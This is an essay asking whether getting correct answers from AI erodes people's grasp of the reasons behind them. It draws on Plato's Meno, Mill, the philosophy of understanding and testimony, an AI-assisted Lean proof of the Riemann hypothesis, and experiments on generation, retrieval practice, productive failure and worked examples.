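# Whether getting correct answers from AI weakens people's grasp of the reasons behind them

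## What is it to believe a truth without grasping the reasons?

Answer delivery occurs when an AI system states a conclusion, with or without an explanation, before the user has tried to reach one. If the conclusion is correct, the user ends up with a true belief but may not grasp the reasons for it. Grasping the reasons means knowing why the belief is true well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases, defend it, and say what would overturn it. People held true beliefs without this grasp long before computers, because they relied on doctors, teachers and encyclopedias. AI systems now let people acquire such beliefs in seconds, including on questions they would once have had to work out for themselves.

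Suppose an advertisement claims that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly. The only evidence is a randomised trial that assigned trained athletes by chance to the drink or a placebo, and those who got the drink did better. An AI assistant that compares the claim with the trial should return the verdict "insufficient evidence", because the trial did not include the people the claim is about. This example comes from *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), which sets out a mathematical model of how people learn by checking claims. Now suppose that Ines and Tom both get this verdict and believe it, but only Tom can say why it is right.

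### Plato's road and Mill's dead dogma

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks Meno to compare two guides to the town of Larissa, one who has walked the road and knows it, and one who has never been there but has a right opinion about the way. Meno suggests that the man with knowledge will always succeed and the man with right opinion only sometimes. Socrates disagrees, because someone whose opinion is always right will always guide people rightly. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion.

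Socrates answers with the legend of the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless their owner tied them up. He says true opinions do good while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" unless a person ties them down with "causal reasoning". They then become knowledge and last. Socrates admits that this account is conjecture, but he claims to be certain that right opinion and knowledge differ.

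If a friend asks about the drink this afternoon, Ines and Tom will give the same advice, so grasping the reasons makes no difference yet. On Plato's account, the difference should appear later, when memory fades or somebody argues the other way.

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asked how people hold an accepted opinion when it is true. He answered that unless they discuss it fully and often, they hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He thought they might abandon such a belief at the first thing that looks like an argument, or keep it as a prejudice that no argument can change. Mill denied that a person with such a prejudice knows the truth. He wrote that the conclusion of educated people who have never considered the other side may be true, "but it might be false for anything they know".

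Mill treated mathematics as an exception because all the argument lies on one side, so a student who follows the proof understands the grounds for the result. In most other subjects, a person also has to know why the rival view fails. Even in natural science, he argued, we do not understand the grounds for believing in oxygen until we know why the older theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, cannot be right.

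Mill also considered the reply that ordinary people can leave difficult objections to specialists. He granted this for the sake of argument, but said the specialists would still need to meet the objections in their strongest form. This shows only that some people must grasp the reasons, not that everyone must. His evidence that unexamined beliefs decay was informal, and consisted mostly of his observations that Christians of his day professed their creed but followed custom in how they acted.

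### True belief, knowledge and understanding why

Philosophers now define these terms a little differently from Plato. A true belief is any belief that fits the facts, including a lucky guess. On the traditional analysis, knowledge also requires justification, and most philosophers think it matters how the person came by the belief, for instance through good evidence or a reliable process. By that standard, Ines may well know that the evidence is insufficient, provided that her assistant is reliable and she has good grounds for trusting it. She learned it by what philosophers call testimony, which means she was told it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who learns that the next train arrives at 4:15 because someone says so. That person can know the arrival time without working out the timetable.

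To understand why something is true is to grasp how it depends on its reasons. Several scholars of ancient philosophy, including Julia Annas, hold that Plato's word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding" in the modern sense. If they are right, the tethered opinion in the *Meno* corresponds to understanding why, and Ines can have knowledge in today's sense without having *episteme*.

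Even someone who can state the reason may not understand it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person apparently knows why the tides rise and fall, but would naturally still ask how the moon's pull does this. Similarly, if Ines's assistant had added "because the trial studied trained athletes", she could have remembered that reason along with the verdict, and repeated it when asked, without seeing why it mattered who was in the trial.

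The philosopher Alison Hills has tried to specify what someone lacks when they believe a truth without grasping the reasons for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, she lists six abilities: following someone else's explanation, explaining the matter in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reason, giving the reason for the conclusion, and doing each of the last two in similar cases.

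Some philosophers deny that understanding consists of abilities. Paulina Sliwa holds that ordinary knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Christoph Kelp imagines a being who knows everything but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He argues that this being would surely understand everything, so understanding cannot be the exercise of abilities. A defender of the ability view can reply that the being could know every proposition and still fall short of understanding, which is the point in dispute. The disagreement matters less for experiments than it might seem, because even if understanding is only a richer stock of knowledge, experimenters would still detect it by seeing what people can do.

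Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. A teacher can explain how type 2 diabetes works, and the class may still not understand it. Stephen Grimm argues that telling can transmit understanding, using the example of a colleague who is asked why she is late and answers "traffic". The listener understands at once, seemingly because he already knows about roads and cars. Tom may have understood the sports-drink verdict in the same way, from one sentence of explanation, because he already knew something about trials. So a person who is given an answer can still grasp the reasons for it, though much depends on what they already know and what they do with the answer.

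Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. It overlaps with testimony, but it concerns who did the work rather than where a belief came from. Ines offloaded the job of comparing the claim with the trial. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that offloading is often useful because it saves time and effort, but that performing well with a tool doesn't guarantee performing well later without it.

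### Five things a person might be able to do

Suppose two months have passed and neither Ines nor Tom has access to the assistant. The question "Do they still understand?" is too vague to test, but it can be split into questions about five abilities. A person can have some of these abilities without the others.

Recall is the ability to say what the verdict was. Ines may do this as well as Tom, but if they both forgot the verdict, only Tom could work it out again from a description of the trial.

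Explaining the verdict means saying why it is right, which is that the trial's participants were trained athletes and the claim is about people who do not train. A memorised sentence can be mistaken for an explanation, so Hills has good reason to require that people use their own words.

Transfer means applying what one has learned to a case one has not practised. Trattner's test case is the claim that a reading app helps adults who are learning a second language, when the only randomised trial was in children. Ines's verdict about a drink does not help her here. Tom again asks whether the people in the trial match the people in the claim, and he withholds judgment because they do not. A careful test would also include claims that the evidence does support, because somebody who had merely picked up the habit of answering "insufficient evidence" would get those wrong. For example, a trial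 in office workers who rarely exercise does bear on a claim about adults who do not exercise regularly.

Defending the belief means answering objections to it. A friend points out that the trial was randomised and that the drink beat the placebo. Tom can agree with both points and reply that they are evidence only about athletes. Ines can say that the AI reached this verdict and that it is usually right. That is a kind of reason, perhaps a good one, but it does not answer the friend's argument.

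Finally, a person may be able to revise the belief, which involves knowing what evidence would overturn it and giving it up when that evidence arrives. Trattner tests this with a "flip question", in which respondents see several changes to how the researchers gathered the evidence and choose the one that would alter the verdict. The table draws on his versions of the sports-drink case.

| Evidence about the drink | Right verdict on the claim |
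|---|---|
| It beat a placebo in trained athletes | Insufficient evidence |
| It beat a placebo in younger trained athletes | Insufficient evidence |
| It beat a placebo in trained athletes, in a trial of ten weeks instead of eight | Insufficient evidence |
| It beat a placebo in adults who do not exercise regularly | Accept |
| It did worse than a placebo in adults who do not exercise regularly, though it helped athletes in another trial | Reject |

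Ines knows the top row of the table, while Tom can work out the whole table from the single rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial.

Defending a belief means keeping it, while revising it means changing it, so a stubborn person can look good at defending and a pliable person can look good at revising. Stubbornness and pliability match the two faults that Mill described. To tell either person from Tom, an experimenter has to present both good and bad objections and see whether people respond to them differently.

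### What a fair test needs

Observing AI users cannot show whether getting answers from AI weakens any of these abilities, because people choose whether and how to use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some college students use ChatGPT while they read about a scientific topic and wrote an essay, then grouped those students by how they had used it. On a test taken beforehand, the groups' average scores already ranged from 26.5 to 42.9 percent correct, although one group had only seven members. Any later gap between such groups could reflect these earlier differences. Randomly assigning who gets the AI avoids this problem.

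The usual labels for kinds of AI use also need some care. Direct-answer use means asking the AI for the solution or the finished text, and explanation-seeking use means asking for hints or explanations while doing the task oneself. Contractor and Reyes call these automation and augmentation. In one conversation they present as augmentation, a student asks which technical challenge facing CRISPR, a gene-editing method, is the most important to address first. One of their study's essay prompts asked students to analyse almost exactly that question, so ChatGPT was delivering conclusions even though the student was seeking explanations.

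The AI's answers should also be correct, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that people had learned its mistakes. But as Trattner points out, a study in which the assistant is always right cannot show whether people would catch its errors. Measuring overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output when one could have found the error, requires varying whether the advice is correct.

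Then there is the comparison group. The effect of practising with AI is always a difference:

effect = average later score after AI practice − average later score after the comparison activity

Trattner gives an invented example in which people later judge 70 percent of new claims correctly after practice with AI, 70 percent after practice without it, and 60 percent after no extra practice. The AI then has no effect compared with practice without it, and adds ten percentage points compared with no extra practice. Practice without AI is the reasonable comparison for a student who would otherwise have done the exercises, but no practice may be the reasonable one for someone who would never have looked into sports drinks. To isolate the effect of how answers are delivered, an experimenter can give everyone the same verdict and explanation and vary only whether these come before or after the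 person's own attempt.

The outcome should be measured by a test that people take without the AI and that contains new cases, so that remembering an answer is not enough. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, compare the problem to cramming, which can produce a good mark the next day but little lasting knowledge. They criticise an analysis that pooled 69 studies to measure learning and reported a large gain in "academic performance". They think this gain probably reflects immediate success at the task.

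Researchers usually report such gains in standard deviation (SD) units. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which describes how spread out the scores are. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are common ways to calculate this effect size. If the standard deviation on an exam is 10 points, an effect of 0.5 SD is a gap of 5 points.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. When students could use AI during the final test, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 SD higher than those who had not. When they could not use AI in the test, the difference was −0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the test, and the two results come from different studies with different students, so the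 exact size of the gap deserves little weight. Still, a score earned with AI is poor evidence of what a person can do alone.

Ideally the test also comes after a delay, so that it measures what people can still recall or do days or weeks later. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at school or work. Few experiments do this. Contractor and Reyes searched for randomised studies that compared students with and without AI on an unaided test, and found 14 that met all their criteria. Their summary lists a delayed retention test for only one, a trial that retested 69 beginner programmers aged 10 to 17 after a week. The other outcomes are exams, post-tests and a skills test. Measures like these can detect recall and some transfer, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a student would defend or drop a belief if someone challenged it.

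## Does it matter, if the belief is true and the source reliable?

Suppose a good experiment found that Ines can recall the verdict on the sports drink but do nothing else with it. She could still ask why that should bother her, since the verdict is right and came from a reliable assistant. Philosophers have debated versions of her question for decades, mostly with human experts in mind.

### The case that little is lost

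John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) starts from the fact that each of us believes a great deal without having the evidence for it. Hardwig proposed that if you have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it. You don't need the expert's evidence, and often you couldn't assess it if you had it. A layperson who insists on working everything out alone will rely on cruder judgement and make more mistakes, so Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

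Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors that reported the lifetime of charm particles. None of the 99 could have run the whole experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

People also lose track of reasons they once had. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that we need not drop every belief we can no longer justify. People rarely keep track of why they believe things, he reasoned, so such a rule would make them give up almost everything they believe. He proposed instead that a person should stop believing something if they come to think their reasons for it were bad, and may otherwise keep believing it.

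Alvin Goldman called a related difficulty the problem of forgotten evidence. In "Internalism Exposed" (1999), he imagined Sally, who read in a reputable newspaper that broccoli is good for you and has since forgotten where she learned it. Goldman judged that her belief is still justified. If she had read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that, her belief would be unjustified, even though she would recall exactly the same things now. The justification therefore depends on how Sally acquired the belief, even if she can't remember. By this standard, Ines's belief is justified too.

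Hardwig, Harman and Goldman make a strong case that Ines is entitled to her belief. But forgetting reasons is different from never having had them. Someone who once worked through a dozen trials may forget them all and still check who took part in each new one. Harman's rule also works only for people who remember where a belief came from. If Ines forgets that the assistant gave her the verdict, she will not reconsider it when she learns that the assistant misreads trials of this kind. Harman discussed experiments in which people kept beliefs even after learning that the evidence for them was bogus.

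Paulina Sliwa goes further, having argued in "Understanding and Knowing" (2015) that understanding is just knowledge. If so, a speaker who knows the reason should be able to pass on understanding by stating it. Her earlier paper "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) defends taking advice on right and wrong. Someone who suspects that self-interest is skewing their judgement, for example, may do well to ask a friend.

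### Can an explanation supply the abilities?

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills described Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral questions, and asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking about them. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills allowed that, if eating meat is wrong, Eleanor may now know that it is, but denied that Eleanor understands why.

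Hills thinks the difference lies in the six abilities on her list, which she developed further in "Understanding Why" (2016). Let *p* be the conclusion and *q* the reason for it, and let *p′* and *q′* be a similar conclusion and reason. The table applies her list to Ines as if the assistant had added "because the trial studied trained athletes".

| Ability | In Ines's case | Is the added sentence enough? |
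|---|---|---|
| Follow someone's explanation of why *p* | She sees the point of the sentence | Yes, if she knows roughly what trials are for |
| Explain why *p* in her own words | She puts the point differently without losing it | Not by itself |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Told that the trial was in athletes, she says "insufficient evidence" | Yes, from memory |
| Give *q* as the reason for *p* | Asked why the evidence is insufficient, she says "athletes" | Yes, from memory |
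| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Told that a reading app was tested only in children, she withholds judgement about adults | No |
| Give *q′* as the reason for *p′* | Told the verdict on the app, she points to the children | No |

The assistant could help with the last two rows by stating the general rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial. Ines would then have to judge which differences matter, because the rule doesn't list them. For a reading app, age probably matters and eye colour probably doesn't.

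She would also have to use the rule, not just accept it. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the other premises are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still declines to draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and the list grows without end. At some point a listener has to make an inference, and adding another statement can't do that for them.

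Unlike the Tortoise, most listeners can already reason about the subject and lack one fact, which is why a colleague can explain her lateness with the word "traffic". In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston described lecturing on his work on three-dimensional spaces. He could convey some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true. So an explanation can give all six abilities to someone who already has the background, but perhaps only the ones a person can imitate from memory to someone who doesn't.

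Sliwa can accept this by saying that if Ines is stumped by the reading app, Ines doesn't yet fully know why the verdict on the drink was right. Sliwa and Hills would then agree that Ines lacks something but disagree about whether it is further knowledge or a skill.

Hills's list also leaves out defending and revising a belief, which experts expect of each other. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, recommends that oral examiners ask doctoral students where a proof uses a hypothesis, what fails without it, and what they would try next. Written exams could ask them to find the flaw in a bad proof. These questions come closer to testing those abilities.

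### What is understanding worth?

Ines could grant that she lacks these abilities and ask what they are worth to her. In "The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good" (2003), Linda Zagzebski observed that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a reliable source makes a belief more likely to be true, but once the belief is true, the source's reliability seems to add nothing to its value. If so, Ines can't defend her belief by counting the reliability of its source as a second good in addition to its truth.

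In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig argued that knowledge is worth no more than its parts, whereas understanding has a value of its own because it involves grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another. He imagined a reader who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, but who happened to pick up an accurate book when most of those available were wrong. Kvanvig thought this reader was too lucky to count as knowing the facts, yet still understood the subject. Stephen Grimm disputes this, arguing that such luck can undermine understanding too. Whether or not Grimm is right, Kvanvig gives no reason to object to AI as a source. If Ines could answer every such question about the trial after reading what the assistant wrote, she would have the understanding Kvanvig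 values.

Zagzebski thinks understanding is hard to get from someone else. In *On Epistemology* (2009), she held that a teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student might come to understand. But in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she also defended believing things on the authority of others. A person can value understanding and still take most things on trust.

Hills's argument for the value of understanding is strongest in ethics. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she may do the right thing without responding to what makes it right, and she cannot justify her choice to anyone who disagrees. On most factual questions, Hills saw little wrong with deferring to someone who knows better, so her argument gives Ines little reason to study trial design for the sake of one drink. The argument would be stronger if Ines had to advise other people and answer for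 the advice.

### The Riemann hypothesis after its proof

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of what is left to want once a belief is certain. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. A smooth function called Li(x) approximates it, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards

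|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of his zeta function. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function's zeros, meaning the inputs at which it equals zero, are complex numbers whose real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line where the real part is ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis and that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers had also accepted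 the proof. Together, these checks settled that the hypothesis is true.

No one understood the whole argument at that point. Alpöge had guided the approach, but Claude had worked out parts of it in areas he had not yet mastered. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the release, objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the document. The association also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the certification resolved that doubt within a day. It also complained that the announcement "fails to advance mathematical understanding in the same way" as the century of work it built on, and that complaint still stands.

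Thurston had described the same wish decades earlier. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result. He compared this to beginners with computers printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding they have no use for the list.

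Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He assumed that other mathematicians wanted the answers. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, although many interesting questions remained open. Thurston blamed this partly on papers that outsiders found too hard to learn from, and partly on his mistake about what his colleagues wanted. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding", he wrote, adding that they also wanted credit for theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to share his way of thinking and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

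*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from the written record as the ultimate goal of proof.

In 1994 the two sides' concerns were hard to separate, because mathematicians checked proofs largely by understanding them. Thurston said that the reliability of mathematics came mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and he called formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Alpöge's proof is as reliable a record as Jaffe and Quinn could have wanted, but mathematicians had it before they understood it. They kept working after 21 November because they wanted more than a reliable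 record.

Mathematicians still wanted to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. In their certificate, the communities looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". The mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the proof historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but said that the "rigorous human understanding" it requires was still to come. The institute said its prize rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre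 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shortened version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not always easier to follow.

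Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, also wrote a guide to the argument with the help of several AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, which it leaves unproved. Someone who mastered the draft would understand why the inequality implies the hypothesis, but would still have to rely on Lean for the inequality itself.

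A much shorter outline shows how unevenly an explanation can work. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, gives the gist in three steps:

1. Deep results in number theory put a ceiling on certain sums over primes.
2. A zero to the right of the middle line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
3. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about its centre, so there are none to the left of the line either, and they must all lie on it.

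A reader with no training can understand step 3. Any zero on the left would have a partner on the right, and step 2 has ruled out zeros on the right. The reader can also see that this step depends on the symmetry, without which there might be zeros on the left. But the same reader has to accept step 1 on the guide's testimony, because understanding it takes knowledge the reader didn't already have.

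Some of what mathematicians want is practical. Thurston noted that a breakthrough usually contains a new way of thinking, and that good ways of thinking tend to work on more than one problem. If understanding were valuable only as a means to further theorems, an AI system that supplied those theorems too would make it unnecessary. Tao resists this outcome in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), where he set a problem meant to explore how AI could enhance human understanding of mathematics "rather than substitute for it". The foliations story also counts against the purely practical view, because Thurston was supplying theorems quickly and his colleagues left the field anyway. But they wanted credit as well as understanding, and we can't tell from his story how much each mattered.

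### Whose grasp has to exist?

Hardwig's argument assumes that a chain of trust ends with people who have the reasons. Each of the 99 physicists had some of those reasons, and together they could account for the experiment. When the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis, the chain ended in software that had checked every step, and no group of people could have explained the whole proof. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts leaves open whether anything is missing in such a case. Nearly everyone who has commented on the proof, including those who certified it, wants somebody to understand it.

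They may still disagree about who that has to be. Hardwig saw that, in the case of his physicists, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower is the community and not any one member. Thurston can be quoted on both sides. He wrote that mathematical understanding was embedded in people's minds and in the "social fabric" of their community, and he compared mathematicians to a soccer team, which we judge as a whole and not by who scores. In a 2010 online post, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he said that mathematics exists only in a living community "that spreads understanding". Yet he thought his colleagues had missed *personal* understanding in foliations, and he did not suggest that they should have been content with his.

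Suppose that in a few years thirty number theorists understand the whole proof, and all other mathematicians believe the theorem because those thirty vouch for it and Lean has checked the proof. If it is enough for someone in the community to understand the proof, nothing is missing any longer, as long as others can consult the thirty and new people replace them as they retire. But if each individual's own understanding matters, every other mathematician still lacks something the thirty have, although for most of them it may not be worth years of study.

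Ines is in the same position as those other mathematicians. Plenty of doctors and statisticians can explain the verdict on the drink. On the communal view, it doesn't matter that she doesn't understand it, as long as there are enough such people and she can reach them, while on the individual view she lacks something no matter how many of them there are.

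## Why might working out an answer teach more than being told it?

Even if only specialists need to grasp the reasons for a belief, they still have to learn them. Psychologists have long compared people who produce an answer with people who are given the same answer. Producing it often helps people remember or understand more, but beginners can learn more from being shown, and researchers still disagree about when each approach works better.

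### Producing an answer and recalling it

The simplest experiments used single words. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave some students cards that read "rapid, fast" and asked others to complete cards that read "rapid, f" with a synonym. Everyone said both words aloud. The clues were strong enough that students nearly always supplied the intended word, so both groups ended up with the same words. Students who had produced the second word later recognised more of these words than students who had read it. In a later experiment with rhymes, students recalled 68 percent of the words they had produced and 61 percent of those they had read. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) pooled 86 studies of this generation effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

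These students already knew the word "fast", so, as Slamecka and Graf pointed out, producing it may have been a kind of recall from general knowledge that taught them nothing new. When Slamecka and Graf tested recognition of both words in each rhyming pair, they also found that producing the second word had improved memory for that word but not for the first. By analogy, someone who works out a conclusion might remember it better without remembering the premises any better. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) describe the effect as robust and say it extends to trivia questions and mathematical problems, but they add that it can shrink or vanish. In arithmetic, for example, McNamara and Healy found an advantage only when people used strategies for retrieving answers from memory.

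Recalling recently studied material has a larger effect, though it takes time to appear. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read short passages about the sun and sea otters. They then either reread a passage or wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without finding out what they had missed. The table shows the share of each passage they recalled in the final test.

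| Practice | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |

Students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but much less after two days. In a second experiment, students who had read a passage about 14 times recalled 40 percent of it a week later, while students who had read it three or four times and then recalled it three times remembered 61 percent. The rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it. A study that tests AI users a few minutes after they read an answer could therefore get the opposite result from one that tests them a week later.

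Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) showed that this testing effect differs from the generation effect. They gave people incomplete words and told some to fill in the first word that came to mind, and others to recall words they had studied earlier. Those who tried to recall the studied words remembered more on a later test.

The students in Roediger and Karpicke's study had all read the passage before they tried to recall it, so the testing effect is not evidence against being told things. A person who reads an AI's explanation and tries to reproduce it the next day could benefit in the same way. If they look the answer up again instead, they lose the chance to practise recalling it.

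### Explaining and failing

People can recall a passage without understanding it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) studied understanding, which is closer than recall to a grasp of reasons. They had 14 eighth-grade pupils read 101 sentences about blood circulation and explain what each one meant. Another ten pupils read the text twice without being asked to explain it.

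Textbooks leave out many of the links between facts, and Chi and colleagues thought that explaining would lead pupils to fill them in. One pupil read two sentences, one saying that the septum divides the heart in two and the other that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. The pupil added that the septum must be there so that the blood "doesn't get mixed up", which neither sentence had stated.

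The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points between the first and last tests, and the others by 22. On the harder questions, which required pupils to go beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One asked why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. The text didn't explain this, so pupils had to work out that the lungs are close to the heart and that the blood is still under enough pressure not to flow backwards. Pupils could look at the text during the test, so these differences reflect understanding more than memory.

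However, the pupils who explained spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the text, compared with an hour and six minutes for the others, so some of their extra gain may come from the extra time. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) also describes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning but reduced others.

Chi's pupils had a correct text from the start, whereas the educational researcher Manu Kapur gave pupils problems that they were almost sure to fail. He called the method productive failure, because a teacher then uses the failed attempts to explain the correct solution. *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) describes a trial with 14- and 15-year-olds in Singapore who had not yet learned about the standard deviation. One class spent two lessons in groups of three, trying to invent a measure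 of three footballers' consistency from the number of goals each had scored in each of twenty years. The teacher then spent two lessons on their ideas and the standard formula. The same teacher taught another class the formula from the start, and that class solved more practice problems and also had homework.

The groups in the first class invented about seven measures each, but no group arrived at the standard deviation. The class still did just as well at calculating it in the final test, scoring 8.70 out of 10 against 8.69. It scored higher, 6.12 against 3.01, on questions where pupils had to judge flawed measures of spread.

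Kapur argues that a failed attempt shows pupils where their existing ideas work and where they don't, which prepares them to see why each part of the formula is there. Suppose a pupil adds up how far each year's total is from the average and finds that the differences above and below it cancel out. When the teacher squares the differences, the pupil already knows what problem this solves. A pupil who learns the formula first may see squaring as just another step to remember.

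Kapur and Bielaczyc tested whether pupils only needed to see several imperfect solutions, rather than invent them. They gave another class seven solutions from the first experiment, rewritten clearly, to study and rank. This class scored 3.44 on the conceptual questions, while a class that had invented its own solutions scored 4.77. In a third experiment, the teacher told one class about ten important features of the standard deviation, including why the deviations have to be made positive. A class that had first tried to invent a measure still did better on the conceptual questions, though no longer on the rest of the test.

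The third experiment is the closest to asking an AI for a full explanation, and it suggests that stating the reasons does not fully make up for the missing attempt. But each experiment compared only two classes, which might have differed anyway. In two later studies, reported in *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, Kapur assigned pupils at random and again found that those who tried first understood more and were better at applying what they had learned to new problems (transfer). *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants, in which attempting problems first improved understanding and transfer by an average of 0.36 SD. It found no loss in the ability to carry out the calculation. Kapur co-wrote the meta-analysis and had developed the method it assessed.

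Everyone in these classes was eventually told the answer. The evidence on productive failure therefore supports trying a problem before getting an explanation, but it gives no reason to think that people would learn as much without the explanation.

### Why beginners often learn more from being shown

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, offers a reason to show people the solution first. We can keep only a few new things in mind at once. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem has to compare where they are with where they want to be, choose a step, and remember what they have already tried. This search can use up the attention they need to notice the general pattern of the solution, so they may reach the right answer and learn little from it.

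Suppose a pupil has to solve c(a + b) = d for a. A beginner might multiply out the bracket, move terms back and forth, and lose track. A worked example shows the pupil how to divide both sides by c to get a + b = d/c, then subtract b to get a = d/c − b. The pupil no longer has to search for the steps and can use the time to study why each one follows.

Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). Pupils who studied worked examples finished the practice much faster than pupils who solved the same problems themselves. They then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. They had learned the procedure well, but they did no better than the other pupils on problems with a different structure.

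Direct teaching can improve transfer too. Kapur and Bielaczyc describe a study in which Klahr and Nigam (2004) compared two ways for children to learn how to design a fair experiment, one that changes a single factor at a time. Children taught the principle explicitly did better than those left to discover it alone, and they were also better at judging the designs of other experiments. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) reviewed research of this kind and concluded that people new to a subject "should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it".

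Klahr and Nigam's result is compatible with Kapur's, because the children who worked alone never got the lesson that Kapur's pupils got after failing. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) ran a sharper test, in which primary-school pupils all got a lesson on working out the energy efficiency of light bulbs, either before or after trying problems. The pupils who were taught first did better. The meta-analysis that Kapur and Roll describe also found weaker results for younger children when problem solving came first. They suggest that older students are better at solving problems and at judging their own attempts, and add that the studies of young children tended to follow the method less closely.

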